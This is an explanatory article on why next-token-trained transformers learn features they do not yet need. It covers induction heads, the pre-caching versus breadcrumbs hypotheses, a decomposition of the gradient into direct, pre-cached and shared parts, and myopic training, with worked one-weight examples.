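# How neural networks learn features: precomputed features and shared circuits

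## Why a next-token predictor learns features it does not need yet

A language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. Yet researchers find that trained models also compute quantities that this prediction does not require. Two explanations are precomputed features and shared circuits. In the first, the model computes a quantity at one point in a text because later predictions will use it. In the second, the quantity appears there because the same circuit runs at every point in the text, including the points where it helps.

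### How a transformer works and how it learns

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence. At position $t$, the model has access to the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ and outputs a probability for every token that might come next, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$.

At each position the transformer keeps a long vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The vector begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, a linear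 map turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

The model alternates between attention layers and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks). MLP layers work on one position at a time, and only attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives each position a weight based on how well its key matches. It then adds up the values in proportion to those weights and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. Because a head can't use later positions, information only moves forwards, so position 5 can affect position 9 but not the other way round.

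The weights, the adjustable numbers in all these layers, are the same at every position. The vectors at positions 3 and 300 differ, but they go through the same matrices.

During training, a loss at each position measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total loss as a sum over positions, $\ell = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_n$. The gradient of this total gives the rate at which the loss would change with a slight change in each weight. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using new text each time. A backward pass computes the gradient by tracing each position's loss back through every operation that contributed to it, including attention. If an attention head at position 9 took a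 value from position 5, gradient from the loss at position 9 flows back to whatever produced that value. Researchers can block this route with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but lets no gradient through in the backward pass.

### Features, probes and circuits

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) defines a feature as a linear component of the residual stream at a given layer and position. This is the inner product $\langle w, r \rangle$, where $r$ is the residual stream and $w$ is a fixed direction. For example, the inner product with one direction might be high whenever the subject of the current sentence is plural.

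Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe. They run the model on many texts for which the quantity of interest is known, record the residual stream, and fit a linear model that predicts the quantity from the vector. The probe may learn to do the task itself and so overstate what the network had computed. Wu and colleagues guard against this in their synthetic experiments by probing for a quantity that no linear model could compute from the inputs. A feature may also be present without anything in the model using it, so researchers test for use with ablation. They remove the feature or component, in the simplest case by multiplying its activation by zero, and measure how the predictions change.

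A circuit is a set of components that together compute something identifiable. The standard example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, summarise as the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]: if A came before B once, expect B after A again. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". It takes two heads in different layers:

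1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head in a lower layer copies in the information that the preceding token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in a higher layer issues a query that matches positions whose preceding token was "cat". The key at "sat" fits.
3. The value from that position carries "sat", and the induction head adds it to the prediction.

One layer cannot do this because the key in step 2 depends on what another head wrote in step 1. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They also showed that these heads work on random tokens repeated several times, where knowledge of English could not help.

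What matters here is the timing. The note "preceded by *cat*" sits in the residual stream at "sat" several tokens before anything uses it.

### Which features the next token needs

Rofin and colleagues informally call a feature next-token-useless if some optimal predictor of the immediate next token does not compute it, and next-token-useful otherwise. Suppose a recipe lists three eggs among the ingredients and its method begins "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees". At the token "180", the feature "this number is an oven temperature" is next-token-useful, because a predictor without it would assign too much probability to "grams" and "minutes". The feature "the recipe takes three eggs" is next-token-useless there, but it becomes useful a few lines later, after "Now beat the".

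So whether a feature is useful depends on its position and the kind of text. In the repeated random sequences used by Elhage and colleagues, the tokens are independent on the first pass, so a record of the preceding token doesn't help predict the next one, but on the second pass the same record makes the sequence predictable.

Under this definition, a feature is useful only if *every* optimal predictor computes it. Even a feature that one model uses as an intermediate step in predicting the next token is therefore "useless" if another model can predict equally well without it.

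### The puzzle

Several results suggest that the residual stream at a position holds more than the information relevant to predicting the next token, even though the loss at that position depends only on that token.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the residual stream at a single layer and position predicts the tokens *after* the next one in GPT-J-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The vector at "in" has to yield "New", but it might also yield "York". The most successful method transplanted the vector into a separate run of the model on an unrelated prompt optimised to bring out this information. At best, its predictions matched the model's own later output more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent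 tokens. Simple linear readouts mostly scored between 20% and 30% at the layer where the transplant did best. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for later tokens and in the last layer for the immediate next token.

Pal and colleagues' figures come from one model and 1,000 positions where it had predicted the next token correctly. Their transplant also feeds the second run the tokens in between, so the prediction of "York" depends on "New" as well as on the vector. More importantly, being able to read a future token from the vector doesn't show that the model computed a feature useless for predicting the next token. A feature that stands for New York City helps predict both "New" and "York". Under what Wu and colleagues call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the present prediction are the same ones that later predictions need.

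The results in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) are harder to reconcile with breadcrumbs. The paper studies transformers trained on data from processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens, and a pure next-token predictor could merge them. Shai and colleagues found that the residual stream represents the belief states linearly and contains information about the entire future of the sequence. Rofin and colleagues report something similar for transformers trained on the board game Othello, which represent even squares that make no difference to the next legal move.

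Part of the puzzle comes from stating the objective too narrowly. Each term of the loss concerns one next token, but training lowers the sum of these terms, and all positions share the same weights. Attention also carries gradient from later losses back to earlier positions, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. A commenter on the post adds that because a model has limited capacity, it can do better overall by losing a little accuracy on one token in exchange for a larger gain on later ones. Next-token training therefore allows features that don't help predict the next token, but this doesn't establish which part of the gradient builds any particular one.

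### A task where looking ahead fails

Training does not always find a feature that would improve predictions somewhere in the sequence. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task that shows this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

The task uses a graph with a start node in the centre and $d$ separate arms leading outwards. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and the model must write out the path from start to goal. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only one connection leads into each node. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 such graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models were right about $1/d$ of the time, the rate expected from picking an arm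 at random. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs with as few as two arms.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is based on how training presents the answer. When the model predicts the third node of the path, its input already contains the correct second node, so it can look up the one connection leading outwards from there without considering the goal. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's cues. The model quickly learns to predict every node except the first after the start this way, and those nodes then provide no more useful signal. It must learn the first node from that node's loss alone, which requires getting every backward step right at once. With $|C|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, the search runs over $|C|^l$ combinations,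 and a nearly correct combination does not lower the loss.

Their further experiments support this account. Except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult, trained models given a randomly chosen first node followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When they reversed the answer so that it began at the goal, even small models trained from scratch learned the task. Hiding the correct answer tokens from the input during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models then could not fit even the training data.

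The models fail to learn which arm leads to the goal, even though they need this to predict the immediate next token at the start of the path. That makes the failure an odd example of next-token training yielding only what the next token requires, though it is sometimes read that way and Rofin and colleagues cite it as one. Neither present nor future usefulness settles whether a model will learn a feature. It also depends on which losses send gradient towards the feature, and whether that gradient is still there when it is needed.

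### Three kinds of reuse

"Early" and "shared" are ambiguous in this area because a network can reuse its own computations in at least three ways. The induction head illustrates all of them.

A model can reuse a feature at different positions in a sequence. The previous-token head runs at every position with the same weights, and what it writes at "sat" helps with a prediction several tokens later. A model can also reuse features between tasks. Olsson and colleagues give examples of heads that copy literal repetitions and also match more loosely. In translation, for instance, such a head finds a counterpart of the current word in another language and promotes a counterpart of the word after it. Finally, later learning can build on features learned in the first part of a training run. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of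 training, just as the models became much better at using their context. A feature computed early in a sequence can still be learned late in training.

The model may have learned to write the note "preceded by *cat*" at the first "sat" as a precomputed feature or through a shared circuit. In the first case, later positions read the note through attention, and their losses trained the model to write it, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. In the second, the previous-token head proved useful at other positions, and the same weights run at this one too, which Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. Finding the note at "sat" with a probe is consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

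## Three routes by which the training signal reaches a feature

To find out which losses produced a feature such as "preceded by *cat*", Rofin and colleagues choose one point in the network, the residual stream at one layer and position, and divide the gradient into three parts. The direct part flows back through that point from the loss on the next token. The pre-cached part flows back through it from the losses on later tokens. The shared part never passes through it.

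### Separating the parts with a stop-gradient

Let $r_i^k$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $k$, $\theta$ the weights, and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$ for predicting token $x_{j+1}$. Let $\ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with a stop-gradient on $r_i^k$. The two losses have the same value, but the stop-gradient blocks any gradient from flowing back through $r_i^k$. The difference $\nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ is therefore the part of the gradient that flows through $r_i^k$.

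The direct part is this difference for the loss at position $i$ itself:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{direct}} = \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\text{sg}}$$

The pre-cached part is the same difference summed over all other positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ \nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}} \right]$$

Terms with $j < i$ are zero because information only moves forwards, so only later losses count. The shared part is everything that survives the stop-gradient:

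$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{shared}} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}$$

Consider the first "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", at the layer containing the previous-token head. The direct part of the training signal comes from predicting "on". The pre-cached part includes the signal from the second "cat", where the induction head predicts "sat" using the information that the previous-token head stored at the first "sat". The shared part includes whatever the previous-token head's weights learn from other positions where the head is useful.

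The proof that the three parts add up to the whole gradient takes one line. Start with $\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j$, then add and subtract the gradients with the stop in place:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}} + \sum_j \left[ \nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}} \right]$$

The first sum is the shared part. In the second sum, the term with $j = i$ is the direct part and the other terms make up the pre-cached part.

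This proof doesn't use any property of transformers. The same algebra works for any intermediate value in any network, because the shared part is defined as whatever the other two leave out. The three parts therefore always cover everything, but experiments are needed to find how large each one is and what it does to a particular feature. Rofin and colleagues compute each position's gradient as usual, compute it again with the stop-gradient in place, and subtract. They have to repeat the second computation for every layer and position they want to study.

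The chain rule gives another way to write the first two parts. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $r_i^k$ with respect to the weights. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{direct}} = J^\top \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial r_i^k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{pre-cached}} = J^\top \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial r_i^k}$$

Each derivative on the right is a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and gives the direction in which changing $r_i^k$ would raise the loss fastest. The same matrix $J$ turns both vectors into changes to the weights. Training applies only their sum, so we can't tell from the weight update which part came from the next token and which from later ones.

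Later losses can reach $r_i^k$ only through attention, via the value and the key in each head. The gradient through the value changes what later positions copy from position $i$, while the gradient through the key changes how much attention they pay to it. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) uses a similar division to choose which tokens of a response a language model should learn from in fine-tuning, treating each token both as a label with its own loss and as context for later predictions. To save computation, it keeps only the signal through values. Liu and colleagues argue that the signal through attention weights is small when attention is saturated and heads are large. This shortcut would work badly for the induction head, because it would omit the signal that teaches the model to write the note at "sat", which the second "cat" uses as a key.

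### A worked example with one weight

A simple example is a model with a single weight $w$ that reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. At position 1 it computes $r_1 = w x_1$. At position 2 it uses the same weight to compute $r_2 = w x_2$, then adds $r_1$ to output $\hat{y}_2 = w x_2 + r_1$. Adding $r_1$ stands in for attention. The prediction at position 1 does not use $r_1$, so $r_1$ is next-token-useless there.

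Let $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ and $w = 0$, and let the target at position 2 be 3. The loss is half the squared error, $\ell_2 = \frac{1}{2}(\hat{y}_2 - 3)^2$. With these inputs $\hat{y}_2 = 3w$, so the output is 0 and the error $\hat{y}_2 - 3$ is $-3$. The full gradient is $-3 \times 3 = -9$.

Now take $r_1$ as the chosen point:

- The direct part is 0, since the loss at position 1 doesn't depend on $r_1$.
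- For the shared part, the stop-gradient makes $r_1$ behave like a constant. Only $w x_2$ still responds to the weight, which gives $-3 \times 2 = -6$.
- The pre-cached part is the difference, $-9 - (-6) = -3$. Following the path through $r_1$ gives the same answer, $-3 \times x_1 = -3$.

Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient. A step of size $1/9$ takes $w$ from 0 to 1, which brings the output to exactly 3. The same step takes $r_1$ from 0 to 1. A third of that change comes from the pre-cached part and two thirds from the shared part.

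Researchers can remove either part by changing how they train the model. Myopic training blocks the gradient from later losses to earlier positions, and untied training gives earlier and later positions separate weights. In the example, these changes leave the following gradient on the weight that position 1 uses:

| Training | Pre-cached | Shared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | −3 | −6 | −9 |
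| Future gradient blocked | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Separate weights | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the future gradient is missing, $w$ still ends up at 1, because the loss at position 2 trains it on that position's input, and the shared weight then gives the right value of $r_1$ at position 1. If only the weights are separate, the weight at position 1 is trained by the gradient from the later loss, which depends on $r_1$. With both changes, $r_1$ stays at 0 throughout training. The weight at position 2 could still fit this one example by growing to 1.5. But if the target were always $x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs varied, no value of that weight would work, because the output would not depend on $x_1$.

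The by-product helps here only because both positions need the weight to move in the same direction. If $x_2$ is $-2$ instead and everything else stays the same, the pre-cached part is still $-3$, but the shared part becomes $-3 \times (-2) = +6$, for a total of $+3$. The weight now falls to $w = -3$, where it fits the target, even though the pre-cached part alone would have raised it at the start. The parts are signed contributions, and one can be larger than the total, so they can't always be read as percentages of the credit.

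### The same gradient as a sum over pairs of positions

Wu and colleagues had already divided the gradient in another way, without choosing a point in the network. They treat every position as if it had its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, and set the copies equal only after taking derivatives:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Each term belongs to a position $i$, where the model uses the weights, and a position $j$, where it incurs the loss. In a square grid of these terms, the half with $j < i$ is empty. The diagonal terms, where $i = j$, are the effects of each position's weights on its own loss. The off-diagonal terms, where $j > i$, are effects on later losses, and Wu and colleagues identify these as the signal that encourages pre-caching.

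The example has three possible terms. The weight at position 1 gets 0 from the loss at position 1 and $-3$ from the loss at position 2, while the weight at position 2 gets $-6$ from the loss at position 2. With $r_1$ as the chosen point, the off-diagonal $-3$ is the pre-cached part under both methods. The diagonal $-6$ is the shared part.

The two classifications stop agreeing when the chosen point moves. If the chosen point is $r_2$, the $-6$ becomes direct, because it runs through $r_2$ to that position's own loss. The $-3$ becomes shared, because it runs through $r_1$ and bypasses $r_2$. If the chosen point is instead the sum $\hat{y}_2$, the whole $-9$ is direct, including the $-3$ that Wu and colleagues would count towards pre-caching. In their grid, a term keeps its place whatever feature someone is studying, whereas "direct", "pre-cached" and "shared" describe a path relative to one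 layer and position. This is also why circuit sharing can work, since a signal that is shared relative to position 1 may be direct at position 2, where the model needs the computation immediately.

The papers also differ in how they classify the matrices that turn a residual stream into keys and values. When position $j$ reads from position $i$, Wu and colleagues count those matrices as belonging to $j$, the reader, so their gradient from $\ell_j$ falls on the diagonal. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) treats preparing keys and values as the work of position $i$. For Rofin and colleagues, matrices that read the chosen point directly come after it in the computation, so their gradient is shared. The amount of "pre-caching signal" therefore depends partly on a convention, even for the same model and text.

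### The shared part is a remainder

Rofin and colleagues include every path that avoids the chosen point in the shared gradient. The shared gradient therefore covers much more than cases where the same weights perform the same useful computation at several positions, as the name "circuit sharing" suggests.

Many of these paths lead to weights that cannot affect the feature. If the chosen point is after layer 3 of a 12-layer model, the weights specific to layers 4 to 12 have no influence on the feature, but their gradients all count as shared. So does the gradient on the map that produces the final probabilities. The shared gradient may therefore be much larger than the other two only because most of the network lies above the chosen point. Rofin and colleagues' later measure of influence avoids this problem because it counts a gradient only to the extent that the gradient changes the feature,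 so a weight that the feature doesn't depend on contributes zero.

Some models complicate this by using one matrix both to encode tokens at the input and to produce probabilities at the output. In such a model, a change made to improve the output also changes the start of every residual stream, and so can change the feature. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) tracked the two sources of gradient on such a matrix and found that about 70% of the signal in early training came from the output side. All of that output-side signal is shared under the stop-gradient definition. It does come from reusing weights, but here one matrix is reused for two jobs, which would happen even in a sequence with a single position.

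The definition classifies some signal as shared even though most people would call it pre-caching. Suppose layer 2 writes a feature that is still in the residual stream after layer 5, where a researcher probes for it. If later positions read the feature in layer 3, the signal from them enters the earlier position's residual stream below layer 5, so it never passes through the chosen point.

The one-weight model gives an extreme example. We can add a second layer at position 1 that only copies $r_1$ upwards, while position 2 still reads the original. The copy always equals $r_1$, but with the copy as the chosen point, the direct and pre-cached parts are both 0 and the entire $-9$ is shared, even though $-3$ of it exists only because position 2 reads what position 1 computed. Similarly, no later position in a transformer can read the residual stream after the last layer, so the pre-cached part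 there is always zero, however the features it contains were learned.

The shared part also includes gradient unrelated to the feature's usefulness anywhere. The weights that compute a feature usually contribute to other computations too, and training may change them for the sake of those computations, helping or damaging the feature. A large shared part is therefore weak evidence for circuit sharing in the narrow sense. Untied training is a more specific test because it removes reuse between the two groups of positions and leaves the rest largely in place.

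### One feature can receive signal by several routes

The direct and pre-cached parts have clearer meanings, but they don't sort features into separate classes either. One reason is that Rofin and colleagues define them for a point in the network rather than for a feature. In the one-weight model, $r_1$ is a single number, so the point and the feature are the same. In a real transformer, the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a strong direct signal at some position may be almost entirely about other features. To study one feature, researchers have to measure the effect of each part of the gradient along that feature's direction.

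A single direction can receive both direct and pre-cached signal. In the Madison Square Garden example, the New York City feature gets direct signal from the prediction of "New", and pre-cached signal if later positions read it when predicting "York". The same happens in the numerical example if position 1 outputs $r_1$ as its own prediction, with a target of 2 and the same kind of loss. The direct part is then $-2$, while the pre-cached and shared parts remain $-3$ and $-6$. All three push $r_1$ upwards.

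Pre-cached signal is compatible with the breadcrumbs hypothesis, since the later losses may be reinforcing a feature that the next-token loss would have produced anyway. Under Wu and colleagues' stronger pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features that are irrelevant to the present prediction. To establish this, researchers need to remove the signal and check whether the feature or the model's performance suffers, because a non-zero pre-cached gradient is not enough evidence.

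The two signals can also conflict. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* describes each position as having two tasks, predicting its next token and preparing keys and values for later positions, and points out that the gradients for both flow through the same hidden state. A position with limited room may have to compromise between them. Suppose the target at position 1 is 0 instead of 2. The immediate prediction is best when $r_1 = 0$, but the later one is exactly right when $r_1 = 1$. The total loss is lowest at $w = 0.9$, which makes the prediction at position 1 worse but the one at position 2 better. At that weight the direct part is $+0.9$, the pre-cached part $-0.3$ and the shared part $-0.6$. These sum to zero, so training stops even though each part is still nonzero.

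At the start of the same run, $w = 0$, so the direct part is zero even though $r_1$ already has the best value for predicting the next token. Someone who looked only at that step might conclude that $r_1$ has no bearing on the next token. Conversely, a half-trained model may well be using a next-token-useless feature to predict the next token, and that feature then receives direct signal. We can't tell from the gradient at a single step whether a feature is useful for the next token, so Rofin and colleagues add up the effect of each part over a whole training run.

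## Precomputed features and training without future gradients

Another way to study one part of the gradient is to leave it out for a whole training run and compare the resulting model with one trained normally. Wu and colleagues did this with the part that flows from losses at later positions back to earlier positions. They designed this method, called myopic training, to decide between two explanations of why the residual stream at earlier positions contains information that is useful at later ones.

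### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The two explanations are the pre-caching and breadcrumbs hypotheses. Wu and colleagues describe pre-caching as "deliberate" and breadcrumbs as unintentional, but the hypotheses differ only in whether later losses or the immediate loss trained the model to compute a feature.

Suppose that in the recipe from earlier, the model computes a feature for "three eggs" while processing the ingredients because it helps predict the rest of that line. If the model also uses this feature to predict what follows "Now beat the", the feature is a breadcrumb. If the model kept a running total of the liquid ingredients that didn't help predict any token in the list, and used it only later to predict the description of the batter's consistency, that total would be pre-cached.

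A model that never receives gradient from later losses at earlier positions should perform almost as well as a normal one if breadcrumbs explain all the precomputed features, and worse if pre-caching matters. Wu and colleagues ask this question for each combination of architecture and dataset, so the answer can differ between two tasks, or between a small and a large model on the same task.

### How myopic training works

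Myopic training changes only the backward pass. In the forward pass, each position still reads from earlier positions through attention. Each attention layer works as follows:

1. Copy the residual stream vectors that enter the layer and detach the copies, so that they hold the same numbers but pass no gradient back.
2. Compute queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$ from the original vectors as usual.
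3. Compute a second set of keys $\tilde{k}$ and values $\tilde{v}$ from the detached copies, using the same matrices.
4. Where a position attends to itself, use the original key and value. Where it attends to an earlier position, use the second set.

The output at position $i$ is then

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\Big(e^{q_i \cdot k_i}\, v_i + \sum_{j<i} e^{q_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j}\, \tilde{v}_j\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of all the exponentials, so that the attention weights add up to 1.

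A simple program could do this one position at a time and freeze everything before it, but it would lose the parallel computation that makes transformers fast to train. Wu and colleagues instead rewrite the formula for all positions at once. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold one query, key or value per row, let $\sigma$ turn each row of scores into weights, and let $\text{diag}$ set everything off the diagonal of a matrix to zero. Leaving out the mask that hides later positions, the layer computes

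$$A = \sigma\big(Q\tilde{K}^\top + \text{diag}(QK^\top - Q\tilde{K}^\top)\big), \qquad Y = A\tilde{V} + \text{diag}(A)(V - \tilde{V})$$

In myopic training, $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{V}$ contain the same numbers as $K$ and $V$. Both correction terms are therefore zero, so the layer's output is the same as in ordinary attention. In the backward pass, the corrections restore the gradient from each position to its own key and value.

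The formula also works with other substitutes for the past keys and values. Wu and colleagues take $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{V}$ from a separate frozen model to measure how much a trained model gives up to improve later predictions. They also set both to zero to get a baseline model that receives no information from earlier tokens.

A myopic model can still learn multi-step computations at each position, because the gradient from each loss reaches every layer at that position. Each loss also trains the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, even when they act on detached activations from earlier positions. The model can therefore learn to find and use whatever those positions already contain, such as the tokens themselves and anything computed for the predictions there.

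Myopic training also preserves circuit sharing, because every position still uses the same weights. In the one-weight model, this sharing was enough to give $r_1$ its correct value.

Whether myopic training produces the features an induction head needs depends on the data. In English, "cat sat" predicts the next word better than "sat" alone, so even myopic training rewards the model for copying "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". An induction head could then use that copy to predict "sat" when "cat" appears again. Myopic training gives no such reward on the first pass through a repeated random sequence, because earlier tokens don't help predict the next one.

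### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues first define myopic weights. The definition is simple if every position $i$ has its own weights $\theta_i$. The weights are then myopic if each $\theta_i$ minimises the loss at position $i$, given the weights at earlier positions.

With shared weights, it isn't enough to minimise each $\ell_i$ over $\theta$, because changing $\theta$ also changes what earlier positions compute, and choosing it for that purpose is pre-caching. The definition therefore separates the weights that compute the past, $\tilde{\theta}$, from those that compute the present, $\theta$:

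$$f(\tilde{\theta}, \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}, \ldots, \tilde{\theta}, \theta)$$

A set of weights $\tilde{\theta}$ is myopic if $\theta = \tilde{\theta}$ minimises $f(\tilde{\theta}, \theta)$, meaning that no other weights would predict better in the present if the model's past is held fixed.

The **myopia gap** is the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach. It is never negative. In this framework, the breadcrumbs hypothesis is the claim that the gap is small.

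A small gap shows that a model *could* do about as well without pre-caching, but a normally trained model might still pre-cache. To examine a particular model with weights $\theta^*$, Wu and colleagues use the **local myopia bonus**:

$$\hat{c}(\theta^*) = \max_\theta \big[f(\theta^*, \theta^*) - f(\theta^*, \theta)\big]$$

This is how much the loss would fall if the trained model still supplied the keys and values for past positions, but a different set of weights, chosen only to predict well at the current position, made the predictions. The estimate comes from training a second model of the same architecture from scratch while the frozen original supplies the past keys and values.

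The one-weight model gives a numerical example. As in the earlier case of conflicting signals, let position 1 output $r_1$ with a target of 0, so that

$$f(\tilde{w}, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w + \tilde{w} - 3)^2$$

- The lowest total loss is 0.45, at $w = 0.9$.
- For the myopic solution, differentiate with respect to $w$ while holding $\tilde{w}$ fixed, then set the two equal. This gives $7w = 6$, so $w \approx 0.857$, with a loss of about 0.459. The myopia gap is about 0.009.
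- For the local bonus at $w = 0.9$, fix $r_1$ at 0.9 and choose the best weight for the present predictions. This is 0.84, which lowers the loss to 0.441. The bonus is 0.009.

The bonus is positive because normal training pushes $w$ above the best value for the present predictions. A larger $w$ raises $r_1$, which helps position 2.

The gap and the bonus are close here but can differ widely. Wu and colleagues split the gap into how much predictions at later positions worsen when earlier positions stop precomputing for them, and how much predictions at the earlier positions improve. If both effects are large, they can nearly cancel, so the gap can be small even when a normal model devotes much of its capacity to the future. Measuring the improvement exactly would take a separate training run for every position, so they use the local version.

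The local bonus can also be misleading on its own, because it measures how much pre-caching worsens next-token predictions, not how much pre-caching takes place. A model with spare capacity could precompute many features without worsening those predictions, and its local bonus would be close to zero. If those features were useful later, the myopia gap would still be large.

### When myopic training reaches a myopic model

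In practice, researchers can't search all myopic weights for the best ones. They train one model normally and one myopically, and compare the losses. This assumes that training without the future gradient leads to weights that are myopic in the sense defined above. Wu and colleagues prove that it does, for a suitable step size, if $f$ meets three conditions:

- $f$ is smooth, which means that its gradient can't change arbitrarily fast.
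- $f$ is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount and so has a single minimum.
- $f$ is forward-biased. Roughly, the predictions depend more on the weights used at the present position than on the same weights used at earlier ones.

The proof uses these conditions to show that each training step shrinks the distance between any two sets of weights by at least a fixed factor, so training must converge to a single set of weights.

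A version of the one-weight model shows what can go wrong without forward bias. This version has no loss at position 1, keeps $x_1 = 1$ and sets $x_2 = -0.5$. The output at position 2 is $-0.5w + r_1$, which equals $0.5w$ because $r_1 = w$. Normal training reaches the target of 3 at $w = 6$. Myopic training treats $r_1$ as a constant, so starting from $w = 0$ it lowers $w$ to raise $-0.5w$. But this lowers $r_1$ by twice as much as it raises $-0.5w$, so the output moves further from the target with every step.

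Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers because earlier positions influence a prediction only through attention, while the present position also contributes through its MLP layers. Strong convexity is much less realistic. Reordering the units in an MLP layer gives different weights with exactly the same loss, so a transformer can't have a single minimum. The theorem gives a reason to look for myopic weights by removing the future gradient, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run will find the best ones. A measured gap may therefore reflect poor training as well as missing precomputation.

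### A task that rewards precomputation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task with a feature that is useful only later. Each sequence has 64 positions. The input at position $n$ consists of a random number $x_n$ from a standard normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model must output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \end{cases}$$

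The sum starts at $i = 1$, so $\sin(10x_n)$ may affect the correct output at the next ten positions but never at position $n$ itself. Lowering $p$ delays the first use on average and raises the chance that no position ever uses the value. That chance is $(1-p)^{10}$, or about 90% at $p = 0.01$.

Wu and colleagues describe two ways a two-layer transformer can solve the task. In the pre-caching solution, the first layer computes one sine at each position, and the second layer adds up the ten previous sines. In the brute-force solution, the second layer reads the ten raw numbers and computes all ten sines itself. This is much harder for a network of the same size because a single MLP layer has to approximate a complicated function of ten variables instead of a function of one.

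Two-layer models with a residual stream of 128 dimensions were trained on 30 million sequences for each value of $p$, both normally and myopically. The table gives the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, divided by $p$ to adjust for how often the task requires the sum. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
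|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At $p = 0.3$, the myopic model's loss is more than 300 times the normal model's. At $p = 1$, the myopic model does no better than always outputting zero. Even at $p = 0.01$, where most of the sines are never used, its loss is more than ten times the normal model's.

Linear probes on the normal models found the intermediate steps of the pre-caching solution. The vector that enters the first layer at position $n$ correlates only with $x_n$. After the first layer, a probe can read $\sin(10x_n)$ but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it can also read the ten previous ones. These lie along a single direction in the residual stream, as expected if the model has added them up. The probe can't be computing the sine, because the correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$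 is less than $10^{-20}$. The model therefore computes each sine one layer, and at least one position, before it uses the value.

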